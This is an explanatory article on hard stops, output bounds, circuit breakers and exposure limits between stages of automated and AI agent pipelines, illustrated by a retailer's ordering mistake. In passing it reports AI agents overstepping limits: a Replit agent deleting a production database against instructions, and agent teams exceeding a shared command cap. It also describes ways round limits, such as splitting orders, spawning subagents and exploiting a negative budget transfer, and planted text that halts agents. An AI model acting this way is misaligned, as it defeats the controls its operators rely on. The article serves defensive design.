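# Hard stops and output bounds between stages of automated AI decision pipelines

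## What a hard stop between automated stages is

A hard stop is a limit that blocks one program from passing its output to the next when that output, or the total already committed, crosses a threshold. The program or person under the limit cannot override it. Hard stops are used in automated decision pipelines, which are chains of stages where each stage's output is the next stage's input, often with nobody checking it. The handoff is the point where an output passes from one stage to the next, and a gate is a check at that point that may pass, correct, flag or block the output. Hospitals put hard stops on drug orders, brokers put them on stock orders, and developers now build them between AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next action. Hard stops also hold up some correct outputs, so much of the argument about them is over when to block an output instead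 of issuing a warning or keeping a record, which are less disruptive.

Suppose a retailer buys a snack in cases of 40 packets. A forecasting model predicts next week's demand, an ordering program turns the forecast into an order quantity, and a purchasing program sends the purchase order to the supplier. In an ordinary week, the forecast and the order are both 1,000 cases, which cost $10 each, or $10,000 in total. Then somebody changes a data table, which makes the model count packets instead of cases, and the forecast comes out at 40,000. The ordering program still treats the figure as cases, so the purchasing program orders 40,000 cases, worth $400,000. Nothing crashes, because each program performed its step correctly on the number it received. Without any checks, the retailer learns of the mistake when the supplier phones or the trucks arrive.

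Suppose the purchasing program also writes every order to a log, a record for later reading that requires no action. The line with 40,000 in it sits unread all night. Treynor Sloss (2017), in *Tenets of SRE*, an outline of how Google's site reliability engineers work, writes that people read logs only when something else prompts them to. After the delivery arrives, the log will help the retailer find out when the figures changed.

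An alert is a message asking someone to look while the handoff goes ahead. If the buyer gets an email at two in the morning and the supplier gets the order in the same second, the outcome depends on whether the buyer wakes up before the warehouse starts loading and whether the supplier accepts cancellations. Treynor Sloss also objects to email alerts because somebody must read each one and decide whether it calls for action. He says people can handle at most two events well, on average, in an on-call shift of 8 to 12 hours. A retailer with thousands of products could reach that limit with a few odd forecasts. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google likewise say that relying on people to answer alerts is brittle when time is short.

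A soft stop interrupts the handoff but lets the user confirm and continue. The ordering screen halts at 40,000 and asks the buyer whether the figure is right. A buyer who reads the prompt cancels the order, but one who clicks through dozens of prompts a day may not read it. This habit is common in medicine, where clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95 percent of alerts, according to a Yale team cited by TechTarget. A soft stop also needs a user to respond. If the pipeline runs overnight with no buyer at the screen, either the order waits until morning, which makes the soft stop a hard one for a few hours, or a program answers the prompt. If the program automatically answers "yes," the order goes through.

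The retailer needs an output bound for either a clamp or a hard stop. An output bound is a stated range or maximum that a stage's output must satisfy. Suppose the bound for this snack is 3,000 cases a week. A clamp replaces an out-of-range output with the nearest permitted value and passes it on, so 40,000 becomes 3,000 and the supplier ships three weeks' stock for $30,000. The loss is far smaller, and the shelves stay full. But 3,000 cases looks like an order for a busy week, so nobody at a later stage has a reason to suspect it. If the clamp leaves no other trace, the same thing will happen the following week.

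The hard stop blocks the order, and neither the ordering program nor the buyer can override it, though someone else may be able to. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, who reviewed studies of hard stops in health care, define a hard-stop alert as one that either prevents the user's action altogether or allows it only with a third party's override. While the handoff is blocked, the pipeline needs a fallback, such as using the last accepted value. Here that would be last week's 1,000 cases, which happens to be the right amount. If the retailer hasn't chosen a fallback, by default it orders nothing and runs out of the snack.

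Fallbacks can be more elaborate when the stages exchange text. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a layer between language-model agents that withholds any message containing a rejected claim. It returns the message to the sending agent with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. To keep the pipeline from hanging, the layer caps the number of retries and then removes any claims it still rejects.

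The bound of 3,000 can be too low or too high. Before a public holiday, demand may reach 3,500, and the gate then makes a false stop, blocking a correct output. If a different fault had turned 1,000 into 2,900, the order would have gone out as a missed error, a wrong output within the limits. Raising the bound to 5,000 would prevent the false stop before the holiday but let larger errors through. The fortyfold error is an easy case because almost any sensible bound would catch it.

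A retailer can use a stop and an alert together. Sculley and colleagues recommend "action limits" for systems that act in the real world, such as programs that bid on items or mark messages as spam. The limits should be broad enough not to trip without cause, and hitting one should set off an alert and bring in a person. Because the stop has already blocked the order, a buyer who is emailed an alert at two in the morning can deal with it at seven.

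### Output, exposure and rate

A limit can apply to a single output, as the bound of 3,000 does, to the rate of action, or to exposure, which is the total that could be lost on commitments already made, such as open orders or money lent. Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires all three kinds of limit for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. These brokers must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. Under the text printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), they must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of bounds, whether the excess appears in one order or in several sent "over a short period of time". FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds some firms without reasonable order limits or preset capital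 and credit thresholds, according to its *Market Access Rule*. FINRA also notes that a change in a firm's business may call for short-period controls in addition to order-by-order ones.

The retailer's version shows why. Suppose that, besides the bound on the snack, every other product has a bound at three times its ordinary demand. Unpaid orders, usually $1.2 million, may not exceed $2 million, and the purchasing program, which usually sends about five messages in ten minutes, may not send more than 50 in that time. Compare the unit error with two other faults. In one, the forecasting model doubles its forecast for every product. In the other, the purchasing program gets caught in a loop and repeatedly places and cancels the snack order, sending one message a second.

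| Fault | Snack order (limit 3,000 cases) | Unpaid orders (limit $2 million) | Messages in ten minutes (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit error | 40,000: **stopped** | about $1.6 million | about 5 |
| Every forecast doubled | 2,000 | heading for $2.4 million: **stopped** | about 5 |
| Order-and-cancel loop | 1,000 | about $1.2 million | heading for 600: **stopped** |

When forecasts are doubled, each order is still one the retailer might plausibly have placed, and the fault shows only in the total. This makes an exposure limit slow and rather imprecise. The order that exceeds the limit is no worse than the hundreds before it, and once the limit is reached, it blocks correct orders along with wrong ones until somebody clears it. The total also has to include the order awaiting release. Otherwise the program stops one order too late, and one order can be worth $400,000.

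The exposure limit doesn't catch the loop because each cancellation removes the commitment again. Counting messages catches it within a minute and doesn't require judging whether a particular order makes sense. Agent software already uses related counters. *MANTA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating language-model agents, which ends tool use for a stage after the same tool fails three times in a row (twice for a search tool). The system then drops that agent's contribution, and the other agents carry on.

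### Why a program is a different reader from a person

A human buyer who had ordered about 1,000 cases a week for years would have treated the forecast of 40,000 as advice, assumed it was a typing error, and called to check. A program applies whatever arithmetic its author wrote to 40,000 just as it would to 1,000, unless someone has coded a test for absurd values.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post by the biologist Michael Eisen that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a real case in which two Amazon sellers of an out-of-print textbook based their prices on each other's. Once a day one seller reset its price to 0.9983 times the other's, and some hours later the other moved to 1.270589 times the new price. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by roughly 27 percent. At that pace a $100 book passes $1,000 in the tenth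 round and reaches $23.7 million in about 52. The price peaked on 18 April and fell to $106.23 the next day, when Eisen supposes somebody noticed. He worked out the formulas from the listed prices and never saw the sellers' code, so his remark that the programs had no "built-in sanity check" is an inference, though it is hard to see what else would fit. Nobody seems to have bought the book, but a purchasing program with no price limit of its own might have.

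The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a set of staff answers on Rule 15c3-5, allows a broker to rely on manual checks for an order that a person takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades by hand. If any electronic system takes part in the execution, the checks must be automatic. The staff's reason is that errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound" and spread from one firm's systems across the market.

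Sculley and colleagues complain that machine-learning systems too often pass on their results as bare numbers, with no information about the model that produced them or how to use them. If the forecast had been labelled "40,000 packets", comparing units would have caught the error without any bound. They also warn of "undeclared consumers", programs that read a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. Suppose a staffing program reads the retailer's forecast file to plan warehouse shifts. A hard stop on the purchase order would block the oversized order, but the staffing program would still schedule forty times too many people. A hard stop directly after the forecasting model would have prevented both errors, if the staffing program read only figures that had passed it.

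When the next stage is a language model, it can in principle object, as a human reader might, that 40,000 cases is a strange number, but often it does not. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes agents that reuse a wrong fact or a unit mistake without checking it because it arrives in fluent prose, and later agents that amplify it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its symptom. In 90 percent of the runs of one system, Magentic-One, the agents had evidence contradicting the error but did not use it. All 95 runs ended in a wrong answer or none, so they cannot show how often a receiving agent catches a bad input, but they do show that an agent's general knowledge is a poor substitute for a gate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, takes a similar view in *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with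 incremental recovery*, which tells developers to validate each stage's output before the next stage starts.

### Where the idea comes from

In electrical engineering, finance and software, a circuit breaker is a stop that trips after a measured condition, stays open for a time, letting nothing through, and closes again under stated rules. An electrical circuit breaker interrupts a current too strong for the circuit and, unlike a fuse, can close again afterwards. After the stock market crash of October 1987, a presidential commission called for "circuit-breaker mechanisms" such as coordinated trading halts, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reported. American markets adopted such halts in 1988 and first used them on 27 October 1997. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) examined whether they had a magnet effect, in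 which traders act before an expected halt and so push prices towards the limit that triggers it. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) brought the name into software. Martin Fowler's article *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes the software pattern, in which a wrapper counts failed calls to another program and, past a threshold, refuses to make more. Developers of agent systems have since adopted both the name and the mechanism.

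"Circuit breaker" also has a different meaning in AI research. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a way of retraining a language model. On examples of harmful text, the training pushes the model's internal representations away from their original direction, which disrupts that text as the model generates it. On harmless examples, it keeps the representations where they were. For Llama-3-8B, a small model, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks. The method works inside a single model and does not limit what passes between stages.

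## How a stop is enforced and released

The rules for tripping and resetting a software circuit breaker are a useful model for stops between AI stages, though the breaker detects failed calls, not wrong values.

### The software circuit breaker

Suppose the retailer's ordering program gets each forecast by calling a forecasting service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for designers of cloud software, describes three states for a breaker around that call. In the closed state, every call goes through and the breaker records whether it succeeded. Once failures reach a threshold, the breaker opens and returns an error immediately, without contacting the service. After a waiting time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes, and if they fail, it opens again and the wait restarts. The half-open state limits calls because a recovering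 service may manage only a little work, and the full load could bring it down again.

How the breaker counts failures makes a difference. In the simplest sample code in *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler's article, the breaker trips after five failures, and any success sets the count back to zero. A service that fails on every other call would never trip it. A rolling count avoids this by measuring the share of failures among recent calls. These are the default settings in Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the manual page of a library for Java programs:

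| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Calls in the rolling count | the last 100 |
| Minimum number of calls before the breaker can trip | 100 |
| Failure rate that trips it | 50 percent or more |
| Waiting time while open | 60 seconds |
| Trial calls while half-open | 10 |

Suppose the ordering program requests ten forecasts a second, and the service starts returning errors after working normally for a long time. Engineers repair it 90 seconds later.

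| Seconds after the fault | State | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Closed | 50 calls fail, which makes half of the last 100 |
| 5 to 65 | Open | The breaker rejects 600 calls |
| 65 to 66 | Half-open | All 10 trial calls fail |
| 66 to 126 | Open | The breaker rejects 600 more calls; the repair comes at 90 seconds |
| 126 to 127 | Half-open | All 10 trial calls succeed |
| From 127 | Closed | Forecasts flow again |

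With the breaker, 60 failing calls reached the broken service instead of 900. However, the breaker also made 360 false stops, rejecting calls between the repair and the second trial. A shorter wait would reduce false stops but send more trial calls to a service that is still down. Microsoft suggests starting with a wait of a few seconds and lengthening it to minutes if the fault persists.

These defaults suit busy web services. A pipeline that calls a model once an hour would need more than four days to make 100 calls, and until then the breaker could not open even if every call failed. Resilience4j also counts slow calls, but by default a call is slow only if it takes more than 60 seconds, and slow calls open the breaker only when every call in the rolling count is slow. Developers of low-volume pipelines have to lower these numbers.

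### Checking the value itself

This kind of breaker would not have stopped the forecast of 40,000. The forecast arrives on time and without an error, so the breaker records a success, which may lower the failure rate. Resilience4j's *Class CircuitBreakerConfig* includes an optional test on returned results, so that a bad value can count as a failure. But developers have to write that test, and it is effectively an output bound. Even then, at the default failure rate, the breaker would open only if 50 of the last 100 forecasts were bad. Another option changes the breaker's state after a single result, but the first bad value in a purchase order already costs money, so a gate must check each order before releasing it.

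The following pseudocode checks an order's format, its range, its change since the last accepted value, and the running exposure. `block` ends the procedure and starts the fallback.

```
release(order):
    if order.quantity is not a whole number or order.unit is not "cases":
        block("format")

    if order.quantity < 0 or order.quantity > max_cases[order.product]:
        block("range")                     # 3,000 for the snack

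    last = last_accepted[order.product]
    if order.quantity > 2 * last or order.quantity < last / 2:
        block("change")

    cost = order.quantity * price[order.product]
    lock exposure:
        if exposure + cost > 2000000:
            block("exposure")
        exposure = exposure + cost         # reserve before sending

    result = send(order)
    if result is "placed":
        last_accepted[order.product] = order.quantity
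    if result is "certainly not placed":
        lock exposure:
            exposure = exposure - cost     # release the reservation
```

The format check catches the original mistake if the forecast carries its unit. The range check includes a lower limit of zero because a negative order would have a negative cost and would make room for other orders under the exposure limit. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating language-model agents, reports a similar bug. When one agent handed work to another, it passed on part of its budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by passing on a negative amount. The next version fixed the bug.

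The change check compares the order with the retailer's recent history, which makes it tighter than the range. It stops the faulty order of 2,900 cases that a bound of 3,000 lets through. It also stops the reverse of the unit error, in which 1,000 cases become 25 and the shelves go empty. It misses slow drift, which only a fixed upper bound stops. The price of the book about flies rose by only 27 percent in each round, so a check for doubling would have allowed every step on the way to $23.7 million.

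### Reserving exposure before the action

The exposure check can fail when several copies of the purchasing program run at once and all read the total before any of them updates it. Suppose unpaid orders total $1.9 million and three copies each prepare a $60,000 order. Each copy calculates that its order would bring the total to $1.96 million and sends the order. All three orders pass the check, but together they bring the total to $2.08 million. To prevent this, the gate has to check the total and add the order's cost in a single locked step. The second order would then bring the total to $2.02 million, so the gate blocks it.

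Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the fault with language-model agents. Three agents ran at once under a shared cap of 60 units (thousandths of a US cent), and each call cost 23. When each agent checked the total before its call and recorded the cost afterwards, all three saw an untouched budget and together spent 69 in all 30 trials. When the program locked the total and reserved an estimated 31 units before each call, no trial went over the cap. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the trials show how the fault arises but not how common it is. Khan's catalogue of public reports about agent budgets contains 11 entries with the same pattern.

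Reservations use up capacity. In the locked version, only one of the three agents could run because two reservations of 31 total 62, although two actual calls would have cost 46. Across a larger set of calls, Khan's default estimate averaged 6.2 times the real cost. Counting the tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) brought the estimate close to the real cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Some budget tools avoid estimates by checking the total only after a call returns, so they let one overspending call through before refusing the next. That may be acceptable when a call costs a few cents, but it is much less so for an order worth $400,000.

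The gate releases a reservation when the action fails or the commitment ends, which for the retailer means when the supplier declines the order or the retailer pays the bill. A timeout is harder because the order may or may not exist. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath language-model agents, reserves the maximum cost before an action starts. It releases the reservation if the action certainly did not begin, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement. The pseudocode likewise leaves the reservation in place after a timeout. If the gate released the money and tried again, the retailer could buy the same goods twice while the total showed one order.

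### Where the gate sits

A gate inside the sending program is closest to the source of the error. Placed right after the forecasting model, it protects everything downstream, including the staffing program. But it can share the sender's faults. If the changed data table supplies both the forecast and the bound, the bound will also be in packets. The gate then compares a forecast of 40,000 with a bound of 120,000 and passes the forecast.

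A gate inside the receiving program works no matter which program sends the order, and it can use facts that only the receiver has, such as how much the warehouse can hold. However, it protects only that receiver and cannot account for what the sender has committed elsewhere.

A separate component that every order must pass through is the natural place for an exposure limit, because it can keep one total for all senders and receivers, and its code doesn't have to change when the model does. Microsoft notes that a circuit breaker can run as a sidecar, a helper program beside the main one, with no change to the application. The limit holds only if orders have no other route to the supplier. If the component fails, either orders go out unchecked, in which case the stop is not a hard one, or they wait, and the whole pipeline stops.

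The gate must also finish its check before the action begins. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks run alongside the model by default to save time, so the model may already have used its tools by the time a check fails. A second setting runs the check first. For an agent that can send purchase orders, only that setting ensures that a failed check prevents the order. Input checks run only on the first agent in a workflow, and output checks run only on the final output. To protect a handoff in the middle, a developer has to add one of the separate checks that OpenAI provides around individual tool calls.

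### Limits in prompts and limits in code

A developer can also write the limit into a language model's instructions, as in "never order more than 3,000 cases." The model processes that sentence along with the rest of its input, and its output may or may not comply, so the instruction is only a request. An agent on the coding service Replit, for example, deleted a production database despite an instruction to change nothing. Code outside the model can enforce the limit as a bound by checking the number after the model has produced it and rejecting anything above 3,000, however the model arrived at it.

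Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested a team of three agents on a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. The ordinary team exceeded the limit in all five runs, issuing 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the running count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. When outside code blocked the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20. The team's average score for partial progress was 0.874 with this limit and 0.860 without it.

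Five runs per condition, with one model on one task, are too few to show how well agents in general respect a counter, and a later model might do better. The result for the outside code does not depend on the sample in the same way, because the code blocks the command whatever the agents decide.

However, outside code can enforce a limit only if it counts what the limit applies to. In an earlier trial, Heng's guard tracked an internal ledger, but the limit applied to shell commands. The guard made no difference, and teams issued 22 to 67 commands when the limit was 20.

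*Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026), an article for software developers, gives a sample gate with a less obvious gap, a risk score that can never reach its halt threshold. The code combines several warning signs into the score and should halt the agent at 0.80. One sign, the presence of sensitive data, has a weight of 0.25, but it halts the agent by itself before the code calculates the score. The other weights add up to only 0.75. The gate can still pause the agent at 0.60 or halt it on fixed limits such as 25 tool calls. A developer would find the gap by writing a test that tries to trip each limit.

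### What happens after a trip

Once the gate has blocked the order for 40,000 cases, the retailer has several options.

| Response | Result for the snack | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | No order goes out, and the ordering program receives an error | Empty shelves |
| Hold for review | The order waits for a buyer | Delay, or approval by habit |
| Use the last accepted value | The retailer orders 1,000 cases | The value goes stale |
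| Use a simpler model | The order follows, say, the average of the last eight weeks | Lower quality that nobody notices |
| Shut down | All ordering stops | Correct orders stop too |

The simplest response for the gate is to reject, but the program that receives the error then has to handle it. If that program isn't written to handle a rejection, it may crash, as one of Cloudflare's did when it met a size limit. OpenAI's toolkit can instead hold an action for review, pausing the run until a person or a policy approves or rejects it. If the policy is a program, the review amounts to a second gate. Microsoft describes a breaker that records blocked requests in a journal and replays them once the service is back. This suits card payments better than forecasts, which go out of date. If the supplier is unreachable for two weeks, replaying the journal could send two weekly orders at once, the first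 of them out of date. Replayed orders should therefore go through the gate again.

The last accepted value works well for a week or two if demand is steady. It needs an expiry date so that a retailer doesn't keep using the same 1,000-case figure through a holiday season without making a new forecast.

For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* recommends automatic cutoffs between stages. When one stage's error rate rises, the pipeline switches to a simpler search method or another model. AWS also advises developers to record which version produced each answer, so they can check months later whether the fallback has taken over. A fallback may share the original fault. If the eight-week average reads the same changed data table, it will also count packets, so its output has to pass the same gate.

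A shutdown makes sense when nobody can tell which outputs the fault has affected. AWS recommends saving the output of each completed stage so that a pipeline can resume from the last completed stage. This avoids repeating work after a crash, but it can restore the error after a wrong forecast, because the forecasting stage completed and its output was saved. The retailer therefore has to restart from a point before the data table changed.

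### Why a clamp can hide an error

A clamp avoids all these choices, but the 3,000 cases it passes on are still three times too many, and they now satisfy every later check for a maximum of 3,000. The clamp also discards the size of the error, since a forecast of 3,100 for a busy week and a forecast of 40,000 from a unit error both become 3,000.

A clamped value can also distort the gate's later checks. Suppose the gate records the clamped order of 3,000, which is wrong, as the last accepted value. The next week, somebody repairs the data table and the forecast returns to 1,000. The change check compares the new order with 3,000, finds a fall of two-thirds and blocks it, even though it is correct.

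A clamp is reasonable when the correction is small compared with the value, as with the forecast of 3,100 cases. It should pass on both the original and corrected numbers and never update the last accepted value. The retailer can add a hard stop for large corrections, for example by clamping forecasts of up to 3,300 cases and blocking anything higher.

### When a stop may release

Automatic release suits faults that clear on their own, such as an overloaded server. It works for the forecasting service because a trial call costs almost nothing, whereas a trial purchase order costs as much as any other order. Waiting also does not repair a faulty data table, so the next forecast after 60 seconds is still 40,000. When a wrong value causes the stop, the retailer can run the forecasting model without sending its orders and release the stop once several forecasts in a row pass the checks, or it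 can let a person decide when to release the stop.

Some stops last until a person releases them. If a competitor closes and demand for the snack really rises to 2,500 cases, the change check will compare each new forecast with the old value of 1,000 and block it every week until someone enters a new starting value. Microsoft recommends a manual reset where recovery times vary widely, and Resilience4j has a forced-open state that lasts until someone changes or resets it.

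The threshold for resuming should usually be stricter than the one for tripping. Resilience4j uses 50 percent for both by default, so the breaker closes if no more than four of the ten trial calls fail. A service that still fails at random on 40 percent of calls would pass that test about 63 percent of the time. In Microsoft's version, any failed trial reopens the breaker, so the same service would have a 0.6 percent chance of passing ten trials in a row. An exposure limit can also use two thresholds. If it stops orders at $2 million and resumes just below that, it may release one order and stop again, whereas resuming at $1.6 million gives the retailer room for normal trading.

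A pipeline can also respond to falling quality in steps. *Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) describes a system that saves money by merging several agents' work into one call to a language model. Because merging can lower quality, a second model scores the output from 0 to 1, and the system averages up to ten recent scores. The system has three modes. The first makes a single merged call, the second uses separate calls to gather information and a merged call to reason about it, and the third gives each agent its own call. The system moves to the next mode after two consecutive averages below 0.75, but it needs five consecutive averages above 0.75 to move back one.

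In a test on a code-review pipeline with seven runs per setting, average quality was 0.313 without these steps and 0.724 with them, still just under the quality floor. Token use was 10 percent lower with the steps.

Averaging makes this a poor defence against a single absurd output. Nine scores of 0.85 and one of zero average 0.765, which is still above the floor. Once merged calls are in use, scoring also happens after each run, too late to hold back the output that lowered the average. Ray found that Claude Opus scored identical texts about 0.17 lower than GPT-4o did, so changing the judge could move the pipeline to another mode even if its work stayed the same.

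### Splitting an action and tripping a stop on purpose

Someone can get past a limit by splitting a large action into pieces that each fall below it. Twenty orders of 2,000 cases add up to 40,000, yet they pass every check in the pseudocode. No order exceeds 3,000 cases or is more than double the last accepted value, and the extra $400,000 brings unpaid orders to only $1.6 million.

The defence is to limit each order and also the total across orders, for example to 6,000 cases of any one product in any two weeks. The gate should add up orders by product and payee, regardless of which account or agent sends them. The two-week window should roll forward continuously. If the count reset at midnight on a fixed date, a sender could use the full allowance just before midnight and again just after.

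An agent that can create other agents can also split an action by giving each new agent a piece. *Concordat* blocks this by subtracting each new agent's allowance from its creator's. *Agent libOS* charges each action to the agent that performs it and to every agent above it in the chain. Under either rule, creating more agents does not increase the total budget.

An attacker may instead want to trigger the stop so that the pipeline refuses legitimate work. With Resilience4j's default settings, an attacker can open a shared circuit breaker by sending as many failing requests as everyone else sends successful ones. Ugbomeh's sample gate is easier to abuse because it halts the agent after any tool returns text shaped like an access key. A web page containing such text could stop every agent that reads it.

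Microsoft recommends separate breakers for independent providers so that a fault at one does not block the others. Giving each customer a separate breaker similarly means that an attacker can trip only their own. Developers can also exclude errors that the caller causes, such as malformed requests. Resilience4j can be set to count chosen types of error as neither failures nor successes. For the web page, the better response is to set aside the suspicious text and let the agent continue without it.

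Catching a split action requires a total across all senders, while containing an attacker requires a separate count for each. Quotas that add up to the overall limit meet both needs. Heng allotted 14 of the 20 commands to the agent that carries out the work and 6 to the one that checks it, and none of the five runs went over. But a quota can be too small to use. Khan split the budget of 60 units equally among three agents, giving each 20, but a call had to reserve 31, so none of them could run.

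## How limits are set, and who may change them

The retailer's gate can work well only if its three limits are well chosen: 3,000 cases of the snack, $2 million of unpaid orders and 50 messages in ten minutes. A retailer can base such limits on the loss it can afford, on its past orders, or on the results of testing candidate limits against known mistakes. Each method has weaknesses that the others can partly offset.

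### Working back from a tolerable loss

A fault keeps costing money until someone steps in. The loss per minute, multiplied by the minutes until someone can step in, must therefore stay below the amount the retailer is willing to lose on one fault.

Suppose that amount is $200,000. The retailer can sell surplus stock at a discount, losing a quarter of what it paid. A fault makes the purchasing program send extra $20,000 orders, each for 2,000 cases of snacks. The message limit allows five orders a minute, which adds $100,000 of orders and $25,000 of losses. Losses reach the $200,000 budget in eight minutes. If the fault starts at two in the morning and the buyer arrives at seven, the loss has grown to $7.5 million.

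The retailer could pay someone to respond within eight minutes, every night of the year. It could also slow the program down. A budget of $200,000 spread over five hours allows one extra order every seven and a half minutes. But the program normally sends a message about every two minutes, so a limit that low would hold up ordinary work.

The remaining option is to cap the total value of unpaid orders. A loss of $200,000 corresponds to $800,000 of surplus orders. Adding this to the usual $1.2 million of unpaid orders gives the exposure limit of $2 million. With this cap, the loss no longer depends on when the buyer arrives.

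This result depends on its assumptions. If unpaid orders are already at $900,000 when the fault starts, the program can add $1.1 million before the stop, and the retailer loses $275,000. A separate limit of $800,000 on each night's new orders would prevent this. Fresh fish needs its own limit of $200,000 because the retailer can't resell it a week later, so a fault that makes the program order only fish could lose the full $800,000.

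In finance there may be almost no time to respond. The broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. That averages more than $10 million a minute, a rate that would exhaust a $20 million budget in less than two minutes.

AI agents vary widely in how quickly they can do damage. An agent that wastes 50 cents a minute on model calls takes over three hours to lose $100, which gives a person time to notice. An agent with permission to delete a database can do all its damage in one call. Multiplying the rate of loss by the time a person takes to respond doesn't give a useful limit for the second agent, so the limit has to apply to the action itself.

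### Limits from past data

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to spot unusual measurements. The usual chart places its limits three standard deviations above and below the average. The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread. If snack orders average 1,000 cases with a standard deviation of 100, the limits are 700 and 1,300 cases. When values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, 0.27 percent of correct values fall outside the limits.

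In a pipeline with 100,000 handoffs a day, a false-stop rate of 0.27 percent means 270 false stops a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes more than 22 hours. If ten of the day's outputs are wrong and the gate catches all ten, only one stop in 28 is for a real error. After a month of this, a reviewer may start approving everything.

Treynor Sloss's figure of two events per on-call shift gives a rough target. With two 12-hour shifts, the pipeline could have at most four false stops a day, or one in 25,000 handoffs. Under the normal distribution, that requires limits about 4.1 standard deviations from the average.

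False stops also add up across checks. If correct outputs must pass 20 independent checks and each check wrongly stops 0.1 percent of them, the pipeline stops about 2 percent of its correct outputs (1 − 0.999^20), or roughly 2,000 a day. The total is lower if the checks tend to stop the same correct outputs, but such checks may also miss the same errors.

These figures depend on the bell curve, but many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than the bell curve predicts. For example, a chart based on ordinary weeks sets the snack's limit at 1,300 cases, but a correct order for a public holiday is 3,500.

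Heavy tails multiply false stops most at the strictest targets. With limits at three standard deviations, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, gives about 1,380 false stops a day, compared with 270 for a normal distribution. At 4.1 standard deviations, it gives about 570 instead of four.

An old error in the data can also make a limit too loose. Suppose the retailer calculates its limits from 52 weeks of orders, including the uncorrected order for 40,000 cases. The average rises to 1,750, the standard deviation to more than 5,000, and the upper limit to nearly 18,000 cases. The retailer has to remove known errors first, or use measures that a single value can't change much, such as the median.

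Drift, a gradual change in the data, makes a limit outdated even if it was set from clean history. If demand grows by 1 percent a week, the average order passes 1,300 after about six months, and the gate then blocks most correct orders. Recalculating the limit every month fixes this, but the limit will then follow a slow fault as readily as real growth.

The retailer can avoid assuming a bell curve by using a quantile, the value below which a chosen share of past correct orders fell. Suppose it sets the limit at the largest of 999 correct orders. The next correct order then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the limit, because any of the 1,000 orders is equally likely to be the largest. The retailer needs 24,999 correct orders for a false-stop rate of one in 25,000. One product supplies only 52 a year, so the retailer would have to pool orders across products, for instance by dividing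 each order by that product's usual demand. Pooling works only if orders vary in similar ways across products.

### A limit with a guarantee

Setting a limit at a quantile of correct orders controls how often correct orders are stopped, but gives no information about missed errors. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that can bound the average loss from missed errors without assuming a particular curve.

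Suppose the retailer's shops send in orders by email. A language model reads each email and extracts the quantity, along with a score for how confident it is. The gate releases a quantity only if its score is above a threshold. To choose that threshold, staff check 999 past emails by hand, and these become the calibration set. For each candidate threshold, the retailer counts the wrong quantities that the gate would have released. It then picks the loosest threshold that satisfies this condition:

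```
n/(n+1) × average calibration loss + B/(n+1) ≤ target
```

Here n is the number of calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss per case. If a missed error counts as 1 and everything else as 0, B is 1. With 999 emails and a target of 1 percent, k missed errors give (k + 1)/1,000, which must not exceed 0.01, so the retailer can accept at most nine missed errors. With 98 emails, B/(n+1) is 1/99, which is above 1 percent, so no threshold qualifies even if the model made no mistakes. The method then uses the strictest setting, which here means releasing nothing.

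The extra term accounts for the email that has not yet arrived. If the new email is no different in kind from the other 999, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000. So a threshold that keeps the average loss over all 1,000 within the target keeps the expected loss on the new one within it too. The retailer doesn't know the new email's loss, so the formula uses the largest possible loss, B, which can only make the threshold stricter.

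The 1 percent is a share of all emails. If the gate releases only half of them, up to 2 percent of the released quantities could be wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing no more than 10 percent of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87 percent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many single splits went over 10 percent. A retailer that calibrates its gate once has only one calibration set, so its miss rate may exceed its target. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) derives bounds that hold, with a chosen probability, at every sample size at once. These would suit a retailer that adds checked emails every week and recalculates the threshold each time.

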